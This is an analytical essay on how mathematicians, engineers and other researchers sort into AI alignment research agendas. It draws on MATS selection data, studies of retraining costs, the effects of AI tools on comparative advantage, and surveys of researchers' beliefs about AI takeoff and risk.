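Most economists interested in AI probably study growth, forecasting, labour markets or governance, where they can use their existing methods and publish in their own journals. No reliable count confirms this, and the estimated 10 people who work on the game theory of interacting AI systems are not necessarily economists. A count would also have to separate economists who study AI's effects from those who try to make it safe. For example, an economist who models how AI research speeds up growth might influence beliefs about takeoff speed without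 working on any alignment agenda.

### The case for social scientists

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Askell made the best-known argument for recruiting from another discipline. They argued that training AI to do what people want requires knowing how people reason and how emotion and bias affect their judgements, and that only experiments can settle such questions. Neither author was a social scientist by profession, so their own training doesn't straightforwardly explain the argument.

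Irving and Askell also had a practical reason for involving social scientists. In 2019, most safety experiments used video games, robots or small grids, because AI systems couldn't yet hold a serious discussion about values. *OpenAI on why we need social scientists* quotes their view that the limits of machine learning shouldn't hold back research on the human side. They proposed using people in place of the AI systems in an experiment, such as the two debaters. OpenAI was starting this research, and they announced that it was hiring full-time social scientists.

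Beth Barnes's debates at OpenAI are good evidence for this approach, since she found the obfuscated arguments problem by having people play the debaters. Theorists then did much of the work on solving it, so the agenda needed both experiments with people and theory.

The argument applies to a narrower group than its title suggests, because the work requires people who can design experiments on judgement and reasoning. Many psychologists can do this, but fewer historians or anthropologists can. Researchers can also now run debates between language models, which removes part of the original reason for using human stand-ins. They still need human judges to learn how debate affects human judgement. The mixed results that Carro and colleagues got with AI judges suggest that a psychologist's findings about people may not apply when a model is the judge.

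## How mentors and employers sort people by skill

In the Roy model, people choose their own occupations, but a newcomer to alignment usually needs a mentor or an employer to accept them. Someone who wants to work on agent foundations but gets an offer only from an interpretability mentor will probably start in interpretability, and may well stay there.

The fullest record of such decisions covers the fellows MATS chose for summer 2026. MATS (2026) reviewed its selection process in 31 short, unsigned analyses.

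### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

MATS fellows join streams, each run by one mentor or mentoring team. For the summer 2026 cohort, applicants first ticked the research tracks that interested them, and a language model removed those who clearly fell short. A language model also graded the remaining applicants' skills. Those who scored well enough could apply to particular streams, and each stream ranked the applicants it wanted. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants, of whom 189 were ranked by at least one stream and 126 received offers.

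Many applicants had not settled on one kind of work. The empirical track was ticked by 1,683 applicants and the theory track by 687. Together that is 167 more than the total number of applicants, so at least 167 people ticked both. Among those who received offers, 107 had ticked empirical work and 36 had ticked theory. By the same reasoning, at least 17 of those 36 had ticked both, and their offers could have come from either empirical or theory mentors.

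In MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, about 73% of the 108 people who committed to a stream got one of their top three choices, but a substantial minority of applicants matched with streams they hadn't picked when they first applied.

MATS scored applications centrally before any mentor looked at them, and the scoring favoured some backgrounds. On the empirical track, research skills made up half the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Within the technical part, mathematics counted for 7% of the total score and machine learning engineering for 17.5%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the streams they had applied to. Suppose a mathematician earns the top research score of 4 for work in a distant field. The multiplier cuts it to 2.4, which lowers her total by 0.8, while a perfect mathematics score adds only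 0.28.

Central scores affected which applicants reached the mentors. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides the empirical applicants into fifths by central score. Almost everyone in the top fifth got to apply to streams, compared with 16% of the bottom fifth.

MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* calculates which weights would best predict the streams' choices. The weight on mathematics rose from 7% to 23%, and the weight on machine learning engineering fell to zero. The new weights predicted choices only modestly better. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, they put the ranked one higher 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the old weights. The discount for distant experience was already close to the best value, so mentors probably prefer people who have worked on something similar.

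### Which skills each kind of mentor wanted

MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* comes closest to linking skills with agendas. It groups the empirical streams by subject and fits a logistic regression to each of the three main groups. The regression estimates how an applicant's chance, p, of getting onto at least one list in the group depends on five scores:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·research + b₂·ML engineering + b₃·software engineering + b₄·mathematics + b₅·soft skills

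The odds, p / (1 − p), are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each score is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the applicants differ. If a skill has coefficient b, an applicant who scores one standard deviation higher in it, with the other four scores unchanged, has odds eᵇ times as high. For mathematics in interpretability, b is +1.16, so the odds are e^1.16, or about 3.2, times as high. The table gives eᵇ for each coefficient, so a value of 1 means no effect.

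| | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Applicants | 604 | 699 | 627 |
| Applicants ranked | 41 | 60 | 59 |
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Machine learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

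In interpretability, 6.8% of applicants made a list. One standard deviation more in mathematics would raise an applicant's chance from 6.8% to about 19%. In capability evaluations, where the coefficient for mathematics is −0.11, the same difference would lower the chance only slightly, from 8.6% to 7.8%. Control and oversight mentors favoured software engineering instead (+0.49), and one standard deviation more in that skill would raise the chance from 9.4% to about 14%.

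Among mentors who run experiments, those in interpretability wanted mathematical skill more than the others did. This doesn't fit the common claim that mathematicians belong in agent foundations, but it doesn't settle the question, because the regressions leave out theory-only streams, whose mentors may want mathematics even more.

Mentors also had a lot of room to influence which kind of work people ended up doing, because many people applied to more than one. The three groups of applicants add up to 1,930, but at most 1,064 people applied to streams, by the higher of MATS's two counts, so each applied to an average of at least 1.8 of the three kinds of work. A strong mathematician who applied to all three would have had her best chance of being accepted in interpretability, even if she didn't prefer it.

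The regressions measure applicants' skills, not their fields of study. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* tracks applicants' education by level, such as bachelor's or doctoral, but not by subject. Field of study may still affect the skill scores, since a language model reading an application could give it high marks for mathematics partly because it mentions a mathematics degree.

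### How far to trust the coefficients

Few people made the lists, and the regressions use even fewer because they drop anyone without all five scores. In the analysis of the weights, only 65 of the 147 ranked applicants had complete scores. If the same proportion holds in interpretability, the regression there estimates five coefficients from about 18 of the 41 ranked applicants. I roughly calculate that the true odds ratio for mathematics could then be anywhere from about 2 to 5, and the one for software engineering in control and oversight from about 1.1 to 2.4. The preference for mathematics in interpretability is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the small effects of mathematics elsewhere could be zero.

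The interpretability figures also leave out Neel Nanda, who selects his fellows separately. In MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 14 of his trainees had failed the central screen, but 8 of them were on a stream's list, possibly his own. He may look for something the central scores miss, so including him could change the pattern for interpretability.

The tables are a safer guide than the text around them, which contradicts them in two places. One written conclusion describes control and oversight mentors as weighting mathematics "strongly negative", but the coefficient in its table is +0.15, which is slightly positive. A later summary, MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentions only software engineering and soft skills for this group, in line with the table. In the analysis of applicants' education, the text describes the share with only a bachelor's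 degree as growing, but the table shows it falling from 44% to 35%. The notes to one of the analyses refer to a file called CLAUDE.md, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI system may have done some of the work.

Preferences also differ between mentors. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares each stream's ranking of applicants with their central scores. Roger Grosse's ranking followed the scores closely, with a correlation of 0.88 across 8 people. At the Alignment Research Center, a theory group, the correlation was −0.52, so applicants with lower scores tended to rank higher. With only 6 people, a correlation that size could easily arise by chance.

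### Whether the sorting picks better researchers

Mentors could sort people by skill without putting them where they do their best work. MATS has some evidence on this from a CodeSignal coding test it used in the three cohorts before summer 2026. In MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the test predicted admission fairly well. A random successful applicant outscored a random unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. But among those admitted, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, in groups of 57 to 71 fellows).

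This is weaker evidence against using the test than MATS takes it to be, because mentors rated only the people who got in. If MATS admits weak coders only when they are excellent at something else, the weak coders it admits will do about as well as the strong ones, even if coding skill helps everybody. To find out whether the test works, MATS would have to admit some applicants without looking at their scores.

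The ratings also distinguish poorly between a fellow's different strengths. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation. Mentors seem to have formed one overall impression of each fellow. Such ratings can't show whether a fellow would have been better at a different agenda, which is what comparative advantage depends on.

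The one outside check on the central score in 2026 was a five-hour research engineering task that a joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream set its applicants. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds almost no correlation (0.05) between the central score and the results of the 87 people who completed the task. People with higher mathematics scores were, if anything, less likely to finish in the top half. All 87 had already passed earlier rounds, though, and those with less mathematics may have passed because they were better engineers. Still, an employer who hires by a test like this one may not choose the people an interpretability mentor would.

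### What theory mentors ask for

MATS lists mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory as fields that have produced strong candidates for the theory track of its autumn 2026 programme. But it gives these backgrounds less weight than evidence that an applicant can do hard formal work, ideally writing that the mentors can read.

A programmer who has taught herself to prove theorems qualifies under this rule, and a mathematics degree alone doesn't count. In practice, the rule may favour much the same people as a rule about degrees would. Someone with a doctorate in mathematics has usually written proofs that a mentor can read, and an economic theorist can also send a proof, but a talented engineer may have nothing to show until they have spent months on a paper.

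Mentors within the track want different things. Abram Demski, who studies when people can justifiably trust AI systems, says fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. If both are scored out of 10, someone with 5 in each gets 25, while someone with 10 in mathematics and 2 in philosophy gets 20. He expects a philosopher with little mathematics to struggle with proofs, and a mathematician with no philosophy to struggle to see which theorems are worth proving.

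Even the theory track has places for people with very different training, though a given applicant may suit only one or two of its streams. The Alignment Research Center asks for a strong mathematics background. Another stream, which builds simplified models of how networks learn, asks for mathematical training that includes statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics. A stream on AI welfare asks for people with their own ideas about what makes a being matter morally. A mentor working on how multiple agents interact requires no qualifications and looks for clear and curious thinking, however applicants show it.

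### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and other leading figures for MATS and divided research talent into three types. Connectors come up with new research directions by linking theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

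| Employer or setting | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

These types don't correspond closely to disciplines. Nanda, who has a degree in pure mathematics, is an example of an Iterator, while Paul Christiano, who helped devise AI safety via debate, is an example of a Connector. Even so, a preference for Iterators probably helps engineers, since yams and colleagues found that nearly all Iterators had first proved themselves elsewhere, often as fast-working engineers in industry or academia. The companies also require very strong software development skills in almost every role, which rules out many good mathematicians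 regardless of the agenda they want to join.

For Connectors, earlier training seems to matter less. According to the interviews, people learn to reason about AI safety mainly through a lot of practice, preferably while arguing with others in the field. Small groups rarely wanted more Connectors, since most of these groups had formed around a founder's ideas. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. MATS and similar programmes still had many applicants who hoped to become Connectors. To get jobs, many of them would have had to help with someone else's agenda.

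The interviews measured what existing organisations wanted to hire, not what the field needs. A commenter compared asking organisations about Connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Another, from Anthropic's interpretability team, objected that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager and that its recent work would have been impossible without research engineers. yams replied that one good manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a training programme would still need to produce more Iterators than managers.

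Late in 2025, MATS held another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired only those who needed little help. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague who had worked with them. Ordinary academic references counted for little. One complaint was that every professor calls their students brilliant. The summer 2026 applications show the same pattern, since applicants with references from AI safety organisations were more likely to be selected than those with any other kind. A philosopher or economist with excellent references from their own department may therefore lose out to someone less able who has already worked in the field.

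Employers still preferred Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine experimental work. Interviewees' predictions in 2024 had shown no consistent trend. The new forecast is only a summary of impressions. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the interviewer replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. He thought the three types were still useful, but that companies were starting to look for people who combined the strengths of Connectors and Iterators.

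More demand for Connectors wouldn't necessarily create more jobs for theorists. Most Connectors, as yams and colleagues describe them, can design and run experiments themselves. In 2024, yams and colleagues saw few openings for theoretical research that doesn't build on current AI methods, a category that includes much of agent foundations. A mathematician who only wants to prove theorems might still be unable to get a job even if employers begin to prize original ideas.

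## The cost of changing field, and how AI tools alter it

A mathematician who can't find a job proving theorems could learn to run experiments instead. Her degree limits her choice only if she would lose more by retraining than she would gain.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that she produces 4 units of value a year in theory and could produce 6 in empirical work. If she produces nothing while she retrains, then:

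years needed to recover the cost = (years of retraining × 4) ÷ (6 − 4)

She would need two years of empirical work to make up for the time spent on one year of retraining, and eight years to make up for a four-year doctorate. If five weeks of teaching were enough, she would need about ten weeks. So the decision depends on how much she has to learn and how long the new skill will stay useful.

### What it costs scientists to move

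The closest evidence on what researchers lose by changing field comes from science in general. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill and colleagues (2025) measured how far researchers' new papers departed from their earlier work. They found that the further researchers moved, the less impact the new work had, a decline they call the pivot penalty.

An evaluator for The Unjournal (2025), which publishes reviews of research, praised the paper's data but thought it had neglected the benefits of changing subject. The evaluator also suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields. In alignment, a measure based on journals could exaggerate how far a researcher has moved. For example, a geometer who starts to study neural networks may turn to completely different journals while using much the same mathematics.

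*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a penalty for changing discipline even in admissions to doctoral programmes, where applicants have had little time to build expertise or a network. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the target discipline seems to reduce the penalty by about three-quarters, although the evidence is only suggestive. If so, part of the penalty probably comes from evaluators' doubts about outsiders. Those doubts had some basis, since people who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate. They were also no more likely to do exceptional work.

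In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it would take to get scientists to change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers used an algorithm to compare each scientist's earlier papers with the topic, giving more weight to rare terms that appeared in both. From scientists' decisions to apply or not, he inferred how much extra funding would make up for a less familiar topic.

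Scientists cared as much about moving one standard deviation away from their past work as about a fourfold change in expected funding. Myers shows how small such a move is with the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The virologist's next project might be a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a vaccine for the monkey relative of HIV, or a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. These projects are roughly one standard deviation apart. An earlier version of the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the price of one such move as an extra $1 million a year.

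Myers (2019) estimated in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that scientists would expect about $4 million for a larger move, a 30% change in direction. That is much more than any common NIH grant provides. Myers also compared NIH grant winners with applicants who had submitted equally good proposals but lost because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both differences faded after four to five years.

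Most of the response came from scientists already very close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had an effect on applications about 100 times as large as being at the 80th percentile.

These prices reflect the expense of laboratory equipment and scientists' attachment to their subjects and colleagues, as well as the effort of learning a new field. Someone who could change subject in a month but doesn't want to would look the same in Myers's data as someone who needs three years of study. The high price doesn't mean that targeted funding is wasteful, because the scientists who pursued it may have been productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost.

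### Why alignment may be cheaper to enter

People entering alignment often have less to give up than established biomedical scientists do. Most respondents to AE Studio's survey were under 30, and a newcomer can rent computing power instead of buying laboratory equipment. The field is also young, so newcomers have less earlier work to catch up on.

Richard Ngo argues that physicists and mathematicians often overestimate how much theory they need before starting deep learning research. He says the field is much shallower than theirs, and that they can begin with first-year university mathematics and learn the rest as they go. He considers coding a much more important prerequisite. Alignment theory, by contrast, seems to him to need exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical intuitions.

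If Ngo is right about both, a mathematician can move into experiments much more easily than an engineer can move into theory. Agent foundations could then consist mostly of mathematicians, even though most mathematicians work elsewhere. Ngo offers his claim as career advice from experience, without data on how long people took to retrain.

Researchers who stay with their topics can also lose impact when their field changes quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) follows machine learning researchers through the period after 2013, when deep learning transformed their subject. Those who stuck more closely to their earlier topics tended to publish more, but their work had less impact. This loss of impact built up gradually over the decade.

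This is compatible with the pivot penalty, although the two look like opposites. In the Roy model, a researcher who moves may have a lower s in the new work, but v may also have fallen in her old work. If moving cuts the number of results she can produce by 40%, she still gains when each result in her old subject is worth less than 60% of one in the new subject.

The machine learning study doesn't show that any particular researcher should have moved, because those who changed topic may have been the ones with most to gain. They were also already working in machine learning, so their experience is little guide to what an algebraist or a philosopher would have to give up to enter the field.

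### What short courses achieve

Myers was surprised that virtually no major science funder pays researchers just to change their focus. Some AI safety programmes do something close to this. ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches machine learning skills to people who want to work on AI safety, and provides their accommodation. It ran twice in the first half of 2026.

| | January–February | May–June |
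|---|---|---|
| Applicants | About 370 | 571 |
| Participants who finished | 29 | 26 |
| Holding or pursuing a doctorate | 7 | 12 |
| Over a year as a software engineer | 7 | 4 |
| Interpretability, before and after | 3.7, 7.0 | 3.7, 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, before and after | 4.0, 7.0 | 3.0, 6.0 |
| Evaluations, before and after | 4.5, 7.9 | 3.7, 7.3 |

The summer group had more academics, from subjects including epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and fewer experienced engineers. Its average gain across the three topics was 3.1 points, compared with 3.2 for the winter group. The academics may have learned about as quickly as the engineers, but ARENA would have to publish the scores by background to confirm this. The scores are also ratings of confidence. ARENA chose people partly for their programming ability, so a particle physicist who passed its coding test may find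 retraining much easier than most particle physicists would.

The summer participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. By that estimate, the course saved them about a month. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, so retraining may be hard partly because it is difficult to persist without a programme.

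The employment results are less informative. Six summer participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had secured them before the course started. Another six were in a hiring process, including two who said it resulted directly from attending. In ARENA's winter group, four were in a hiring process, and 24 were applying for jobs or planning to. At the end of the autumn 2024 course, ARENA counted four people with full-time roles and 24 of 33 applying or planning to apply. ARENA collected these answers as each course ended, so they don't show who found work later or which research agenda they joined.

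The organisers of another AI safety course followed their participants for longer. They estimated that 18 of 342 were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 (36%) were doing so roughly full time by early 2024. Many of those who moved into the field might have done so without the course, since they were already interested in AI safety when they applied.

The MATS fellowship gave newcomers credentials and contacts as well as skills. In *Where do MATS alumni go*, a 2025 survey of 123 former fellows, 32 credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Engaged alumni were more likely to respond, but the answers fit the evidence from doctoral admissions. Newcomers may be capable of good work before anyone in the field is willing to vouch for them.

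### When AI supplies the skill

Retraining takes less effort if an AI system can do the part of the work that a newcomer never learned. This could change who should do which work, depending on whether AI multiplies people's skills or narrows the differences between them. In the table, the first figure for each person is the number of theory results they could produce in a year, and the second is the number of empirical results they could produce instead.

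| | Mathematician | Engineer | Comparative advantage in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 or 3 | 1 or 2 | Mathematician |
| AI doubles everyone's empirical output | 4 or 6 | 1 or 4 | Mathematician |
| AI brings everyone to 8 in theory | 8 or 3 | 8 or 2 | Engineer |
| AI brings everyone to 8 in both | 8 or 8 | 8 or 8 | Neither |

Doubling everyone's empirical output leaves the mathematician with the comparative advantage in theory. If AI makes the mathematician and the engineer equally good at theory, the engineer gains that advantage, because he gives up only 2 empirical results to do theory while she gives up 3. If AI makes them equal at both, their training no longer gives them a reason to choose different agendas, though they may still disagree about which is more valuable.

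Some evidence on empirical work comes from a study of automated alignment researchers that Anthropic published in August 2026. The study covered ten target failures, and 28 human researchers contributed ideas on seven of them. Anthropic did not treat this as a direct comparison between people and AI, so the study doesn't establish how much AI work equals a given amount of human work. It also can't show which row of the table is most accurate. To find out, researchers would have to give mathematicians and engineers the same AI tools and measure whether the gap between them shrank.

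On the theory side, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, all produced by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, one person would take almost 14 years to check all 722.

A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether the assumptions describe the system they care about. Lean could confirm all three of Thornley's theorems about shutdown, but that wouldn't address Thorstad's objection that the first theorem leaves out the effect of a request. Finding the right definitions is much of the problem in agent foundations, so a lot of the work would remain even if proofs became easy to produce.

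### When AI labour stops being scarce

People sometimes argue that comparative advantage will keep human researchers useful even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI system could produce 20 theory results or 40 empirical results a year, while a mathematician could produce 4 theory results or 3 empirical results. If she works on theory, her 4 results save the AI a fifth of a year, which is enough time for it to produce 8 more empirical results. If she ran experiments herself, she would add only 3, so theory is still her best contribution.

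This works because the AI system's time is scarce. Ricardo's example likewise assumed that Portugal couldn't bring in English workers. If a laboratory can run another copy of the system for $20,000 a year, it can replace her 4 theory results for $4,000. She still has a comparative advantage in theory, but nobody would pay her a living wage for it. If demand for computing power raised the cost of a copy to $1 million, her year's work could be worth up to $200,000. The value of her work would also fall if a few copies could finish all the theory worth doing, because the time she saved them would have no other use.

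As AI labour gets cheaper, skill at coding or proving theorems becomes a weaker reason to choose an agenda. Long retraining also becomes riskier. A mathematician who needs eight years for a doctorate to become worthwhile would be worse off for doing one if AI could do the same work within five years, but a five-week course would still have been worth taking.

The work left for people may be checking what AI systems produce. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cites an economic model in which the cost of automating work falls exponentially while the cost of verifying it remains limited by human biology, so growth comes to depend on how much people can check. This fits with what employers expect, which is that people with original research ideas will become more valuable, since someone has to decide which results deserve attention.

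Training could still matter for checking. A mathematician may be quicker to notice that a definition is too weak, and an engineer to notice that an experiment succeeded because of a bug. If debate and other scalable oversight methods let people with little specialist knowledge judge AI research reliably, mathematicians and engineers will lose some of their advantage as checkers too.

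## Separating training from beliefs about AI progress

Suppose a mathematician who expects a fast takeoff goes to work on agent foundations. She may have chosen it because she is good at proofs, or because she thinks people will have too little time to learn from experiments. Her beliefs about timelines or tractability (how much progress extra work on a problem is likely to bring) could also have led her there. Her choice alone doesn't show which of these mattered.

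### Three causal pictures

Training could act directly. The mathematician would then choose theory because she does it well, whatever she expects from AI.

Training could also affect which research people choose by shaping their beliefs about AI progress. Mathematicians often study what happens as a quantity grows without limit, so they may find it natural to picture AI systems far beyond today's, come to expect a fast takeoff, and choose theoretical research for that reason.

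A common cause could also explain both a researcher's training and her choice of work. A teenager who loves abstract argument might study mathematics, join an online forum where many people expect a fast takeoff, and meet a mentor or funder there who supports theoretical research. If she had studied engineering instead, the forum might still have led her to the same work.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 mathematicians expect a fast takeoff, but 20 of 100 engineers do. In both groups, half of those who expect a fast takeoff and a tenth of the rest choose theory.

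| Number choosing theory | Expect a fast takeoff | Don't expect one | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 30 of 60 (50%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |
| Engineers | 10 of 20 (50%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Mathematicians are 16 percentage points more likely to choose theory, but the gap disappears when we compare people with the same belief about whether AI takeoff will be fast. Mathematicians are 40 points more likely to expect a fast takeoff, and people who expect one are 40 points more likely to choose theory. Multiplying these two differences gives the whole gap (0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16).

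Training may still matter. The table would look the same whether studying mathematics made the extra 40 people expect a fast takeoff or a love of abstraction led people both to mathematics and to that belief. In the first case, training caused the entire gap, and teaching mathematics to 100 future engineers would raise the number who choose theory from 18 to 34. In the second case, teaching them mathematics would leave the number at 18.

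If training acted directly and belief had no effect, the table would instead show 34% of mathematicians and 18% of engineers choosing theory in both belief groups.

Even so, equal percentages within a belief group don't rule out a direct effect of training. Suppose 30 of the 60 mathematicians who expect a fast takeoff love abstraction, and 18 of those 30 (60%) choose theory, as do 12 of the other 30 (40%). Suppose also that all 20 engineers who expect a fast takeoff love abstraction, and 10 of them choose theory. Half of each group then chooses theory, as in the table. But among people who love abstraction, 60% of the mathematicians choose theory and only 50% of the engineers do, which is a direct effect of training that the table doesn't show.

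People's choice of research can also influence their beliefs. Someone who has spent five years on theory has heard the arguments for it many times and has a reason to want them to be true. A survey that measures beliefs and work at the same time can't show which came first.

### Patience, temperament and support for theory

No published survey seems to cover alignment researchers' degrees, research agendas and views on takeoff speed together. The available studies measured related things, such as temperament or beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive.

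AE Studio's survey, which reached alignment researchers mainly through one forum, measured how much they discount the future. Respondents chose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. Psychologists usually summarise such answers with a number, k:

value today = amount ÷ (1 + k × days of delay)

A person's k measures how steeply they discount future rewards. A payment of $100 in 50 days is worth about $67 today to someone with a k of 0.01, and about $95 to someone with a k of 0.001. Alignment researchers generally had a low k, meaning they were patient. Those with a higher k tended to see more promise in theory, with a correlation of 0.19 (p = 0.03).

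This is a small effect. Squaring the correlation shows that discounting accounts for less than 4% of the variation in support for theory. With about 125 respondents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.35. AE Studio also looked at many pairs of answers, and about one in twenty unrelated pairs would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

It is surprising that people who discount the future more are more supportive of theory, since theory is slow and might be expected to appeal to patient people. AE Studio suggests that people who discount the future feel less urgency about alignment, and so are more open to work with no immediate use. That may be right, but the questions were about money, not how quickly AI would advance, and people who support theory don't necessarily work on it.

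AE Studio predicted researchers' views better than chance using a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. The program used researchers' scores for personality and moral values. How much someone valued liberty was the most useful score for predicting support for slowing AI development, and self-control was the most useful for predicting whether they saw promise in methods of controlling AI.

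Personality scores stay fairly stable through life, so temperament may well come before both a person's degree and their beliefs, as it must to cause both. But AE Studio didn't report whether temperament predicted what people had studied. "Better than chance" can also mean only slightly better, and predicting a view from a self-control score doesn't show that self-control causes the view.

A researcher's community could influence her choice of agenda through beliefs that its members wrongly attribute to each other. Most of the alignment researchers did not expect human-level AI within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did. If a newcomer chose an agenda to fit that supposed consensus, she would be acting on a belief that neither she nor most of her colleagues held, so her own timelines wouldn't explain her choice.

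### Beliefs among AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey of 111 AI experts, measured beliefs about AI itself. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to think that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

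| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Current machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People can always turn off an AI that misbehaves | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers, while safety researchers differed sharply from both on the first three statements. People may go into safety because they hold these beliefs, or adopt them after joining. The sample had only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge, so the gap may partly reflect what one small community thinks. The table also groups people by current job, so it can't show whether mathematicians and engineers believe different things.

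People's knowledge was weakly correlated with their beliefs about AI. Those who knew more about Markov random fields, a statistical tool used in machine learning, were more inclined to think AGI was too distant to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew more about it were less inclined to think people could always turn AI off (−0.30). We would expect these results if training shaped belief, but they could also arise because people read more about what already worries them.

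The survey also included a small experiment in which each participant read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that didn't mention AGI. Their views hardly changed, and the data were too weak to show that any passage had an effect. The reading took less than five minutes, so we can infer little from it about how a four-year mathematics degree might affect someone's views.

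### Interviews with machine learning researchers

The survey took its statements from objections that researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of them chosen from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences. A later analysis compared their answers by subfield. It assigned subfields in two ways, once from how the researchers described their work in the interview and once from their websites and Google Scholar profiles.

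Gates asked whether they accepted the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The table shows the percentage who never accepted it.

| Source of the label | Theory | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | 44% | 55% |
| Websites and profiles | 56% | 35% |

Theorists were more receptive to the argument than deep learning researchers when grouped by the interview labels, but less receptive when grouped by the profile labels. Each group had between about 10 and 26 people, so moving a few people between groups could change the result. The example of the 200 mathematicians and engineers depends on mathematicians being more likely to expect a fast takeoff. That assumption needs much better evidence than this comparison, since the direction of the gap can change with the labels. The labels are also narrower than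 degrees, because nearly everyone interviewed already worked in machine learning.

Beliefs about timelines seemed to affect whether people wanted to do alignment research. Among those who expected AGI to arrive eventually and answered the question, 16 of 45 (about 36%) were interested in alignment research or already doing it. None of the five who thought AGI would never arrive and answered the question were interested. The group was this small because Gates usually skipped the question with sceptics to avoid frustrating them. If sceptics were as likely to be interested as the others, all five would still say no about 11% of the time (0.64⁵ ≈ 0.11).

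Among the 50 people who answered both questions, accepting the argument for danger made almost no difference: 32% of those who accepted it were interested or already involved, compared with 31% of those who didn't. Some of those who declined said that their skills and interests lay elsewhere. Almost all of the interested researchers said they would need to learn more, or would need an incentive or a more specific research question. These answers suggest that skills directly affect whether researchers enter alignment, but they don't cover which agenda researchers join.

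### People who changed agenda

Another approach is to follow the same people over time. Suppose a person's inclination towards theory depends on their beliefs and on everything about them that stays the same:

inclination towards theory = a + b × belief

Here a includes their degree and their temperament, and b is the effect of belief. If their belief changes, then:

change in inclination = b × change in belief

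When someone changes research direction, their degree stays the same, so it can't explain the change, though it may still explain which research they started with.

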